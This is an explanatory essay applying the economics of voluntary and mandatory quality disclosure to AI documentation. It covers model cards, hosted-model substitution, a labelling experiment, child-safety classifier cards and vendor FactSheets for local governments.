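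Open-weight models solve only part of the problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and test it as often as they like. Researchers can look for rare failures and dangerous capabilities and publish the results. But the weights don't include a list of the training data, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released open-weight models while disclosing little about that data.

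Many customers also use open-weight models through a hosting company, which runs the model on its own machines. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets out how a host could advertise a Llama model with 70 billion weights and serve its sibling with 8 billion, or a compressed version that is cheaper to run. An outside checker can download the advertised model and calculate how likely it would have been to produce the host's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) gives two reasons why this is still difficult:

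- A dishonest host can swap the model for only a small share of requests, which saves money and leaves most answers untouched.
- Honest hosts choose their own temperature, standing instructions and other settings, usually without documenting them, so unusual answers may have an innocent cause.

Suppose a host substitutes another model for 5% of requests, and the substitute's accuracy is 10 percentage points lower. Average accuracy then falls by half a point. A customer who tests a model that is about 80% accurate on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so they will probably not notice the drop.

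Closed models are even harder to verify, because there is no public copy to compare them with. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outsiders typically see only a fixed user interface and have to check afterwards, without access to the provider's logs or control over its settings. Customers therefore rely on the provider's word about which model they are using.

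### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Katyal and Kesari observe that labelling can turn a credence attribute into a search attribute, because shoppers can then read about it before buying. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) used a simulated market for AI systems to test how much an incomplete label helps and whether people make good use of a complete one.

The researchers recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin photograph showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time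 on their own.

The pool of ten systems contained three, six or nine bad ones. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was correct and then saw a new pool with the same mix, so they could not find one good system and stay with it. The researchers told them that the mix stayed constant but not how many systems were bad.

The groups also differed in what they could read about each system:

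- With no disclosure, they saw only its name.
- With partial disclosure, they saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a model can do well on a standard test and badly on a customer's own work.
- With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of the training data, which exposed every bad system. Only 30 people had this information, all with the pool of nine bad systems. Each of the other six groups had 50.

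#### What an imperfect label is worth

The pool with six bad systems shows how a label can help even when it is sometimes misleading. It contains four good systems, all with high scores, and two of the six bad ones have high scores as well. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a system with a high score is good:

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3

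The 0.4 is the share of good systems in the pool, and 0.6 × 1/3 is the share that are bad but score high. Before seeing the scores, the chance of picking a good system was only 40%.

The next step is to work out whether delegating pays. A good system earns 27 coins per decision on average (90% of 30), a bad one earns 4.5, and a person working alone earns 16.5. The expected gain from delegating, compared with answering alone, is:

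- without scores, 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 − 16.5 = −3 coins
- choosing a system with a high score, 2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 − 16.5 = +3 coins

So a score that misses a third of the bad systems is enough to turn delegation from a losing choice into a winning one.

#### What participants did with the labels

The table shows how much more participants earned with accuracy scores than without them.

| Bad systems in the pool of ten | Systems with a high score | How many of those were good | Extra earnings per ten decisions |
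|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 36.4 coins |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 23.8 coins |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 8.0 coins, too few to rule out chance |

The gain with three bad systems was slightly more than one extra correct answer in ten. When nine systems were bad, most of the high scores went to bad systems, so the scores helped little. A voluntary test score is therefore most useful in a market where most products are decent.

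With the scores, participants earned more because they picked better systems, not because they delegated more often. Without scores, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Thirty rounds of feedback did little to correct this or to improve their estimates of how many systems were bad.

Full disclosure helped far more. With nine bad systems in the pool, it raised earnings by 91.4 coins per ten decisions compared with no disclosure, or about three extra correct answers. These participants could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole session. Erlei and colleagues suggest that they may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI in general, but the experiment didn't test these explanations.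 If people behave similarly outside the laboratory, they wouldn't get the full benefit of even a perfect model card.

#### What the experiment leaves untested

The price in this market was fixed at what people gave up by letting a system answer for them, so good systems couldn't charge more and their sellers couldn't leave. The experiment therefore tests how the buyers in Akerlof's model behave, but not whether good sellers withdraw. Erlei and colleagues explain that if prices could move, more bad systems would push the price down until it no longer covered the cost of a good one.

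The sellers didn't decide what to disclose, either. In the partial disclosure groups, the software displayed a score for every system at no cost, and participants knew how often a high score was misleading. Real developers choose which results to publish, and customers can only guess how selective the developers have been.

The systems were also simpler than real ones. A system that gets 15% of yes-or-no questions right does worse than a coin toss, and weak commercial models are seldom so easy to recognise. Only two facts about each system mattered, whereas a real customer may also care about fairness, security and behaviour in unusual situations. Participants found out immediately whether each answer was right, which makes accuracy in this market an experience attribute. Customers get no such feedback about the origin of the training data or about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

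## The argument that sellers will disclose without being forced

The owner of a good car in Akerlof's market can accept the price of an average car or keep the car. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered what happens when sellers can get their product's quality certified. In Viscusi's examples, which came from the labour market, certification "unravels from the top down". The best sellers prove their quality first, which lowers the average quality of the rest and gives the next best a reason to follow.

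Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, turned this argument into a general result. If sellers can't lie and can prove their quality for free, buyers end up knowing everything about quality that matters to them. If that were true of AI, no law would be needed to make developers publish model cards.

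### Five grades of model

Suppose AI models come in five equally common grades, and an hour's use is worth $1 to a customer for grade 1, $2 for grade 2, and so on up to $5 for grade 5. Each developer knows its model's grade and can either prove it for free or say nothing. Customers can't tell the grades apart, so they value a silent developer's model at the average for all silent developers, which is $3 when every developer is silent.

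| Round | Grades still silent | Value of a silent developer's model | Who gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | $3.00 | Grades 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | $2.00 | Grade 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | $1.50 | Grade 2 |
| 4 | 1 | $1.00 | Nobody |

Only developers with grade 1 models stay silent, so customers know that a silent developer has a grade 1 model. The averages fall much as they did with the four used cars, but here the good sellers stay in the market and get the full price.

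The rounds make the reasoning easier to follow, but they don't have to happen one after another. Grossman stresses that buyers need no past experience with the seller, because they only have to ask which sellers would gain by saying nothing.

### Why vagueness doesn't help the seller

Sellers can also tell only part of the truth. Grossman's example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see from the size of the box that it holds at most 100, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. A label that reads "at least six apples" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty.

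Grossman's general proof works by contradiction:

1. Any seller can state its quality exactly and receive the full price for that quality, so no seller will accept less.
2. Suppose that two sellers whose products differ in quality say the same thing. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay both the same price, and that price can't exceed what the two products are worth on average.
3. The better product is worth more than that average. Its seller would therefore do better by stating its quality exactly, so the two sellers would not say the same thing after all.

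Milgrom imagined a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more the more the customer buys. The salesman can withhold any of these facts but can't falsify them. The five grades illustrate the proof. No developer accepts less than its model is worth, so the five prices must add up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = $15. Customers who judge correctly on average won't pay more than $15 for all five. Both conditions can hold only if each developer receives exactly what its model is worth.

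In Milgrom's notation, *θ* is the product's quality, *x* is what the salesman knows and *r*(*x*) is what the salesman reports. For every *x*,

E[*θ* | *x*] ≤ E[*θ* | *r*(*x*)]

The left side is the quality a customer would expect after seeing all the facts, and the right side is the quality the customer expects after hearing the report. Averaged over every possible *x*, both sides equal the product's average quality, so the left side can never be smaller.

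In Milgrom's model, the buyer shows "extreme skepticism" by assuming that anything the salesman holds back is as bad as it could be. The model also has a solution in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman says, so the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom sets this solution aside as unnatural because a sensible buyer wouldn't ignore precise and relevant facts. However, a customer who never opens a model card acts much like the buyer who ignores the salesman.

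Neither proof relies on competition. Grossman thought it remarkable that buyers' suspicion would be enough to make even a monopolist with no repeat customers disclose everything. This implies that buyers need a law against lying but gain nothing extra from a law that compels disclosure.

Grossman also considered products whose quality is too hard to describe or prove. The seller can then guarantee something that both sides can observe, such as a car not breaking down, and buyers will treat anything less than a full guarantee as a bad sign. An AI developer could promise to pay customers when its model fails at an agreed task. That would cover failures customers notice, but not the origin of the training data.

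### The premises

The argument needs seven things to be true.

1. The seller knows its own quality. The apple seller has counted the apples, but a developer may never have run the test.
2. Buyers know that the seller knows. Otherwise a missing label could mean that nobody had counted.
3. Disclosure costs little. In round 3 the grade 2 developer gains only 50 cents by speaking, so a cost of 60 cents would keep it silent.
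4. All buyers rank quality the same way. Everyone in Grossman's example prefers more apples, whereas a chatbot that refuses more requests will please some customers and annoy others.
5. Readers draw the right inference from silence. If buyers assumed that an unlabelled box was half full, a seller with ten apples would leave off the label.
6. The seller can reveal everything relevant. Milgrom's buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". In a second version of the model, customers can take in only a few facts, and the salesman gives them the most favourable ones.
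7. Someone can check the statements. Anyone with scales can confirm the weight of a diamond, but nobody can easily confirm a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Both examples are Grossman's.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews three decades of work on this argument and lists eight assumptions behind it. Most overlap with these seven, but one new assumption that matters for AI is that buyers know the range of quality on the market, as they do with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If they don't, one seller's disclosure can make buyers think worse of the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette company wanted to publish the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes were less harmful.

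### What an empty field would mean

If all seven premises held, the reader of a model card could treat an empty field as the worst possible entry. The card for the smile detector had no results by skin type, so a reader would have assumed that the detector failed badly on some skin types. Developers would foresee this, so any developer with a better result would fill in the field, and only those with the worst results would have no reason to do so.

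Vague entries would protect a developer no better than blank ones. Readers would take "over 80% accurate" to mean 80%. If a developer published a score without the test conditions, readers would assume the most flattering ones, such as the easiest version of the test and the largest number of attempts. A developer that had tested its model under ordinary conditions would therefore say so.

Real model cards don't fit this prediction. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. If the argument's premises held, all 13 could stay silent only if they all had the worst possible overlap. It is much more likely that at least one premise fails for this item. The argument is still useful because it replaces a general complaint about secrecy with the narrower question of which premise failed.

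### Salad dressing before and after compulsory labels

The argument is usually hard to test, because nobody outside the company knows what a silent seller is hiding. A new disclosure law can solve this problem by forcing silent sellers to disclose. The 1990 US law that made the Nutrition Facts panel compulsory did this for salad dressing. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared nutrition labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change.

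While labelling was still voluntary, every low-fat salad dressing had a nutrition label and most higher-fat dressings did not. Shoppers who wanted less fat could therefore use the labels to identify the best products, and Mathios concluded that voluntary unravelling was an important market mechanism.

But the process stopped early. Dranove and Jin point out that the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content. If the process had continued to the end, the makers of the moderately fatty dressings would have added labels to distinguish their products from the fattiest ones.

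Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once their makers had to label them. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle, they would have learned nothing bad from the new labels, and the fattiest dressings should have sold about as well as before. The fall suggests that some shoppers had thought these dressings were closer to average in fat. Others may not have thought about fat until every bottle had a label. In both cases, the makers of the fattiest dressings had gained from not disclosing the fat content.

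Salad dressing should have been an easy case for the theory. A manufacturer can measure fat cheaply, a laboratory can check the figure, and the label needs only one number. But the theory also assumes that every shopper would rank the low-fat bottle first, which was doubtful because some people like a rich dressing.

### How often disclosure is complete

Dranove and Jin found that sellers often don't disclose information unless they have to. Hospitals didn't voluntarily publish death rates adjusted for how ill their patients were, and state schools didn't voluntarily publish their standardised test results. Patients would have struggled to verify or interpret the death rates, which partly explains why hospitals didn't publish them. Dranove and Jin found it harder to explain why schools didn't publish their results.

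Their most informative example is health maintenance organisations (HMOs), American health plans that usually provide care through their own network of doctors. Only about half of them voluntarily disclosed their quality through a national committee. Some of the others submitted their data and then told the committee not to publish it under their names. Those plans had already done most of the work of disclosing, so cost can't have been their main reason for secrecy.

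The plans that allowed publication were better on average than the plans that refused, but some that refused were better than some that allowed it. That can't happen if all the argument's premises hold. It also suggests that a gap in a model card doesn't always mean the developer is hiding a bad result.

The first HMOs to disclose tended to operate in highly competitive markets, yet the overall rate of disclosure was lower in those markets. Dranove and Jin say this is consistent with HMOs trying to differ from their competitors. If two HMOs both prove they are good, they may have to compete on price.

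The theory is better at predicting which sellers will disclose first. Dranove and Jin cite substantial evidence that sellers disclose more when doing so takes little money or effort, or when they have more to gain from it. On eBay, for example, sellers posted more photographs of their goods after they switched to software that made posting easier.

The review may make unravelling look rarer than it is, because researchers and legislators pay more attention to markets where information seems to be missing than to markets where every seller already discloses. The review does show that sellers often stay silent even where they could disclose cheaply and credibly.

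### A first model card in child safety

One small part of the AI industry now offers a test of the argument. Online platforms use classifiers, models that sort images into categories, to find images of child sexual abuse that investigators haven't yet catalogued. François, Mitchell and colleagues wrote in April 2026, in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, that fewer than five such classifiers were on the market. Two of them, Safer from the organisation Thorn and Google's Content Safety API, made up the overwhelming majority of those that platforms had disclosed using.

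Developers of tools for detecting child abuse images published little standardised information about how well the tools worked. A safety engineer typically couldn't find out whether a developer had trained its tool on confirmed abuse images or merely combined a nudity detector with an age estimator, although the two approaches miss different material.

François and colleagues blame weak competition, because there are few sellers and few buyers, and switching is expensive. But in Grossman's model even a monopolist should disclose if buyers punish silence, which suggests that weak competition can't be the whole explanation. Some buyers did punish silence, since François and colleagues report that organisations routinely gave up on child-safety tools because they couldn't evaluate them.

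Their other explanation, which they call a "tragedy of first movers", is that nobody wants to publish imperfect results while there are no competitors' results to compare them with. In the example with five grades, the best developer gains by disclosing its grade because customers know that 5 is the top. A classifier that catches 85% of abusive images might be the best in the world, but a customer who has never seen another figure may notice only the 15% it misses.

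On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier, free to organisations it has vetted, with a model card. The card has sections on intended uses, performance for different demographic groups, and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026). ROOST, which makes free safety software and was one of OpenAI's launch partners, called it the first model card for any classifier of this kind (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026).

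Some of the results make the product look good. In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flag from the new classifier would then be about twice as likely to be right (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9), so human reviewers would check far fewer wrongly flagged images.

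Other results are embarrassing. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and states that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video.

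The theory can explain both kinds of result. A developer with a better product has a reason to prove it. Researchers had documented racial disparities in image filters for years, so a card without results by race might have made informed readers suspect something worse. But OpenAI doesn't charge for the classifier, so any reward for disclosure has to come from wider use or a better reputation rather than a higher price.

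ROOST has also tried to make missing disclosures easier to notice. Its review software, Coop, displays a model card by default for every outside tool connected to it, even if all the fields are empty. Safety teams that use Coop can see what a developer hasn't published, which should make them more likely to ask why.

What OpenAI's competitors do next will show whether disclosure spreads in the way that Viscusi described.

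| What a competitor does | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Publishes better results by race and age | Unravelling is under way |
| Publishes a card without those results | The results are poor, or the developer hasn't measured them |
| Stays silent and loses customers | Customers treat silence as bad news, and the developer may have nothing better to show |
| Stays silent and keeps its customers | Customers don't hold silence against the developer, or they can't easily switch |

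The evidence will be hard to interpret. OpenAI's classifier is free, so a customer may switch to it only to save money. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British government's database of abuse images, probably perform differently, and results from different test sets wouldn't show which product is better. ROOST has begun independent research into the accuracy of these tools, which could provide a common measure.

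On 24 November, eight days after the release, Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that other developers in the field still published no model cards, so nobody could tell whether their classifiers did better on images of Black children. The group, which has campaigned for such cards, includes Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, and Camille François, ROOST's founding president. Eight days is too short to conclude much from the lack of cards. A competitor that already had results by race could have published them within the week, but one that had to start testing would need access to images that are illegal to possess in most countries.

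## Why a developer with a good model may stay silent

If readers reason perfectly, Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that only the worst developer stays silent. Economists have since described several situations in which better sellers also stay silent, even when every buyer reasons carefully. In one of the two standard cases, disclosure costs the seller something. In the other, buyers can't be sure that the seller has anything to disclose. Smith derives both in a Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

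### When disclosure is costly

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a fixed cost of disclosure to the argument. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, buyers pay a price equal to the average quality of any products they can't tell apart, and disclosure costs *c*.

1. A seller that discloses quality *x* is left with *x* − *c*.
2. If every seller below a threshold *T* stays silent, their average quality is *T*/2, so each of them receives *T*/2.
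3. A seller exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2.
4. Therefore *T* = 2*c*.

At a disclosure cost of 0.1, the lowest fifth of sellers stay silent. At 0.25, half do, and at 0.5 nobody discloses, because even the best seller, after paying to disclose, would be left with no more than the price of an average product. When the cost is 0.1, buyers know that a silent seller's quality lies between 0 and 0.2, but they can't tell where in that range.

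Sellers as a group gain nothing from disclosure, because the average price is 0.5 whatever they disclose, and four-fifths of them have paid 0.1 to disclose. A law requiring disclosure would make the remaining fifth pay as well, and Dranove and Jin report Jovanovic's conclusion that compulsory disclosure is excessive when cost is the only reason for silence. Smith adds a qualification that matters for AI, which is that if the cost arises because competitors learn something useful, others gain part of what the seller loses.

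#### Trade secrets

Writing a model card costs a large developer little, but what competitors could learn from it may be worth far more. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. Details of training methods and computing power could easily qualify.

In the simple model, disclosure costs every seller the same amount, an assumption that Smith notes is often criticized. The best developer probably has the most to lose from being copied. Suppose that, of the five grades of model worth $1 to $5 an hour, disclosure is free for grades 1 to 4 but costs the grade 5 developer $3 an hour, because proving its quality gives away its methods.

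| Grade | Left after disclosing | Received if silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $2.67 | Silence |
| 2 | $2.00 | $2.67 | Silence |
| 3 | $3.00 | $2.67 | Disclosure |
| 4 | $4.00 | $2.67 | Disclosure |
| 5 | $2.00 | $2.67 | Silence |

The $2.67 is the average of grades 1, 2 and 5. The best developer stays silent along with the two worst, even though no customer has made a mistake. Smith reports that Alfred Wagenhofer found similar outcomes in 1990, in which firms disclosed only moderate values because very good news would provoke a harmful response from someone else.

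An AI developer can usually prove that its model is good by publishing test scores, without explaining how it built the model. Smith's account of competition suggests that the scores are also safer to publish. News that a company is technically ahead tends to discourage competitors, whereas news that the market is lucrative attracts more of them. A developer with valuable secrets should therefore publish its scores but not how it built the model, which is close to what the Foundation Model Transparency Index found.

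#### Lawsuits over training data

Authors and publishers have sued several AI developers for training models on their work without permission. A public list of training data would show other copyright owners whether they had grounds to sue, so a developer may withhold the list even if its model is excellent.

Legal risk differs from trade secrecy because it depends on what the list of training data contains. A developer that had licensed everything could say so at little risk. If lawsuits were the only reason for silence, readers could infer that a silent developer had used data it might struggle to defend in court. But developers also have competitive reasons to withhold the list, so readers can't be confident of that inference, which makes silence safer for a developer with questionable data.

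#### Misuse

Some information could help people do harm. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for models that companies use in their own research. It distinguishes between the training that shapes a model's behaviour and the safeguards, such as monitors and filters, that catch particular violations. Describing the training usually reveals no specific weakness, but describing a safeguard in detail could help someone get past it.

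Much of the damage from disclosing dangerous details would fall on the public, so a developer that cared only about its own profits would give this reason for silence too little weight. It would not make the same mistake with trade secrets or lawsuits. The reason is also narrow, because it can justify withholding the steps of a weapons test, but a developer can still report a good deal about the findings, as Anthropic did in its 16 pages on its tests of Claude Opus 4.

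### When nobody knows what the developer knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. Fear of helping competitors can't be the reason. Dye argued that a manager may have no information and can't prove having none. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors can't tell them apart from managers who have no news.

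Suppose that a developer has run a certain test with probability *p*, and that quality again runs evenly from 0 to 1. Two groups stay silent:

- developers that haven't run the test, who make up 1 − *p* of the total and have an average quality of 1/2
- developers that have run it and scored below *T*, who make up *pT* of the total and have an average quality of *T*/2

Customers pay the average quality of the two groups together. A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent, so this average equals *T*:

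[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pT*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pT*] = *T*

Multiplying out gives *pT*² + 2(1 − *p*)*T* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*T* = √(1 − *p*) × (1 − √(1 − *p*)) ÷ *p*

If three-quarters of developers have run the test, *T* is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or one third. We can check this with 120 developers. Thirty haven't run the test, and their average quality is one half. Of the 90 that have, 30 scored below one third and stay silent, with an average of one sixth. The average for all 60 silent developers is therefore one third, which is what the developer at the threshold would get by publishing.

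The same formula gives these results for other values of *p*:

| Developers that have run the test | Highest score that a developer hides | All developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even a small doubt about whether a developer has tested its model can let many developers withhold their results. Even if 99% of developers have run the test, one in ten stays silent, and nine out of ten of those silent developers are hiding a result.

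In Dye's model, the threshold for publishing is always below the average result, so a developer that knows its result is above average will publish it. A developer with a good AI model therefore stays silent only when it hasn't run the test. In the cost model, a high enough cost of publishing can keep any developer silent, even one that knows its result is good.

Smith's rule of thumb is that cost is the more likely explanation when a firm clearly has the information, as when it blacks out parts of a contract it must file with regulators. Dye's model fits better when disclosure would cost little and outsiders can't tell whether the firm has a result yet, as with some drug trials.

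AI documentation omits both facts the developer knows and facts it may not know. Every developer knows roughly how much computing power it used and which settings it chose for a test. But it may well not know how often its model fails for a small group of users, or how much the test questions overlap with billions of pages of training data.

### Choosing not to find out

A developer also decides which tests to run. Suppose half of all models are reliable and worth $4 an hour to customers, and the other half are unreliable and worth $2. A developer can find out which kind it has with a test that costs the equivalent of 20 cents an hour.

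| Rule | Average return with the test | Return without the test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may keep the result secret | $2.80 | $2.00 |
| The developer must publish any result | $2.80 | $3.00 |

When developers may legally withhold test results, customers assume that a silent developer has an unreliable model and pay $2. A test costs 20 cents and gives an even chance of getting $4 instead, so every developer tests. When developers must publish every result, customers know that a silent developer hasn't tested, and they pay the average of $3. Testing is then equally likely to raise the price to $4 or lower it to $2, which gains nothing on average, so no developer spends the 20 cents.

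Dranove and Jin trace this argument to Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite in 1985 and to later work by Steven Shavell. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose whatever it found.

The loss of testing isn't always bad. In the example, testing only moves money from developers with unreliable models to developers with reliable ones, and everyone pays for the tests. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much spending on information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable.

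Information about product risks is a harder case because customers can use it to avoid harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that a duty to disclose makes better use of what firms already know, but that firms learn more about the risks when they may keep bad results to themselves. Either effect can be larger. The choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure doesn't matter under strict liability, where a firm must pay for any harm its product causes, however careful it was.

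Charnock and colleagues raise the same worry about AI. Developers under pressure to publish information about their internal governance might examine their own practices less closely, in case they had to disclose what they found. This is plausible, though theory supports it more than recorded examples do. A rule could avoid the problem by requiring developers to run the test as well as disclose the result. That works for familiar tests, but a regulator can't require a test for a danger nobody has thought of yet, and those tests depend most on a developer's curiosity.

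Developers can also choose how much a test will reveal. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers that decide which test to run and whether to publish the result, and concluded that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market. If an AI developer reports only that its model stayed below a danger threshold, readers can't see how close the model came to failing.

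### What AI vendors told American cities

The best evidence on these explanations comes from companies that sell AI to local governments. In 2023 American state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 member organisations. Vendors generally have to complete its FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions about their products, before they can join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition publishes the answers in a public registry. Its reviewers mainly check that a FactSheet is complete, and leave each government to judge whether the answers are accurate or useful.

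*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and drew on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored the answers on a three-point scale devised for public-sector AI by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. They settled disagreements by discussion.

| Topic | Scores and findings for 39 FactSheets | Example of an answer |
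|---|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | 16 earned the top score | A tool for handling permits or spotting run-down buildings |
| Training data | 22 earned the lowest score and 10 the middle one | "tens of thousands of images" |
| Performance | 21 gave no results | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", from a vendor that did give a figure |

Of the 21 vendors that gave no performance results, 18 named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. A reader can't tell whether those vendors had run the test and disliked the result or had never run it. Dye's model depends on this uncertainty. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a city couldn't compare one product with another. Some vendors answered the performance question with a marketing figure, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time.

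Answers to questions about responsible AI were little better. Many vendors left fields blank, gave broken links or wrote that their governance process was still in progress.

#### The vendors' reasons

In the interviews, vendors gave reasons that fit both standard models. Several worried about competitors. One feared that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands", because American public records laws let anyone request documents that a government holds. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Vendors, especially small firms without lawyers, also worried about legal risk.

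Other vendors said they didn't have the information. Many had built their products on a larger developer's model, such as GPT-4, and had never seen a list of its training data. Some suggested that the FactSheet offer standard answers for the most common models. When a large developer leaves an item out of its documentation, every company that builds on the model has an honest reason to leave it out too.

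The vendors also disagreed about whether disclosure benefits them. One treated its FactSheet as free publicity, wanted as many people as possible to see it, and said that companies that share more with state and local governments get better opportunities. A privacy specialist at one agency described a vendor that gave imperfect but candid answers because it trusted the agency not to use those answers against it. Kuehnert and colleagues concluded that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as a basis for judging quality.

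This study is a limited guide to the largest developers, because the nine vendors that gave interviews were small, with no more than 200 employees each. The interviews may also be misleading, since a company might rather blame competitors than admit that its results are poor. The FactSheets are stronger evidence. A vendor's accuracy rate reveals very little about its methods, so trade secrecy can't easily explain why 21 vendors reported no results.

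### Competition, modesty and precedent

Three other explanations don't depend on a cost of disclosure in the ordinary sense. The evidence for them is stronger in other markets than in AI.

#### Buyers with different tastes

One city official told Kuehnert and colleagues that they didn't care how an AI product worked as long as it solved the problem. Another said they were always thinking about training data. When buyers differ like this, disclosure can change how hard sellers compete.

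*Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) models two firms whose products differ in quality and in another attribute that is a matter of taste. Some buyers want quality that is good enough, while others always want more. If a firm proves that its product is excellent, buyers may see the two products as closer substitutes and choose between them on price. Both firms then cut their prices. Under some combinations of tastes, a firm with an excellent product earns more by not disclosing its quality, even if disclosure is free.

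In a related model by Oliver Board, a firm may provoke a price war by revealing that it is nearly as good as its competitor. Its profit can therefore fall as its known quality rises.

These models help explain why whole industries oppose disclosure laws. Hotz and Xiao point out that American used-car dealers lobbied successfully against compulsory inspections in 1976, and restaurants fought hygiene grades in Los Angeles County in 1998. If all but the worst sellers gained from disclosure, most members of those industries should have welcomed or ignored the rules.

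In AI, the equivalent would be two developers that both had excellent safety results and withheld them to avoid competing on price. But developers eagerly publish capability scores, which also invite comparison. The explanation would therefore have to apply only to safety, and there is little direct evidence that it does.

#### Countersignalling

People with strong reputations sometimes avoid mentioning their qualifications. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2018) examined whether economics lecturers in one American state who had doctorates used a title such as "Dr". At universities without doctoral programmes, 27% used one in their voicemail greeting and 41% on a course syllabus. At the more prestigious universities with doctoral programmes, the figures were 5% and 1%.

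Economists call this countersignalling, and it requires readers to have some other source of information. In one of Harbaugh and To's examples, quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, and anyone above 0.4 can prove that they have passed a certain standard. Readers have also heard either a good or a bad rumour, and the chance of a good one equals the person's quality *q*. If nobody mentions the standard, readers put a person's quality at 2/3 after a good rumour and 1/3 after a bad one. A silent person can therefore expect an estimate of

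*q* × 2/3 + (1 − *q*) × 1/3 = 1/3 + *q*/3

Someone who barely passed, with a quality of 0.4, can expect readers to estimate their quality at about 0.47 if they stay silent. If readers suspect that only people who barely passed would boast about it, they will estimate a boaster's quality at 0.4. Everyone who could boast is then better off keeping quiet.

The result holds only when the standard is easy to meet. If the pass mark were above 0.5, disclosure would be worthwhile even under the most suspicious reading. Harbaugh and To also found that sellers disclose fully again when the grades are fine enough. Mandatory disclosure can even help a good seller, because nobody can then accuse it of showing off.

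For example, since October 2011 restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, have decided just before each hygiene inspection whether the county may post their letter grade online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that restaurants agreed in only 58% of inspections, although posting was free. Nearly half of the restaurants that refused would have received an A.

Restaurants that earned an A agreed more often than those that earned a B, as the standard theory predicts. But among the A restaurants, the cleanest were about 7 percentage points less likely to agree than the rest. Those with better records on the review site Yelp were also less likely to agree. Bederson and colleagues interpret this as countersignalling, since the best restaurants could rely on their reputation to distinguish them.

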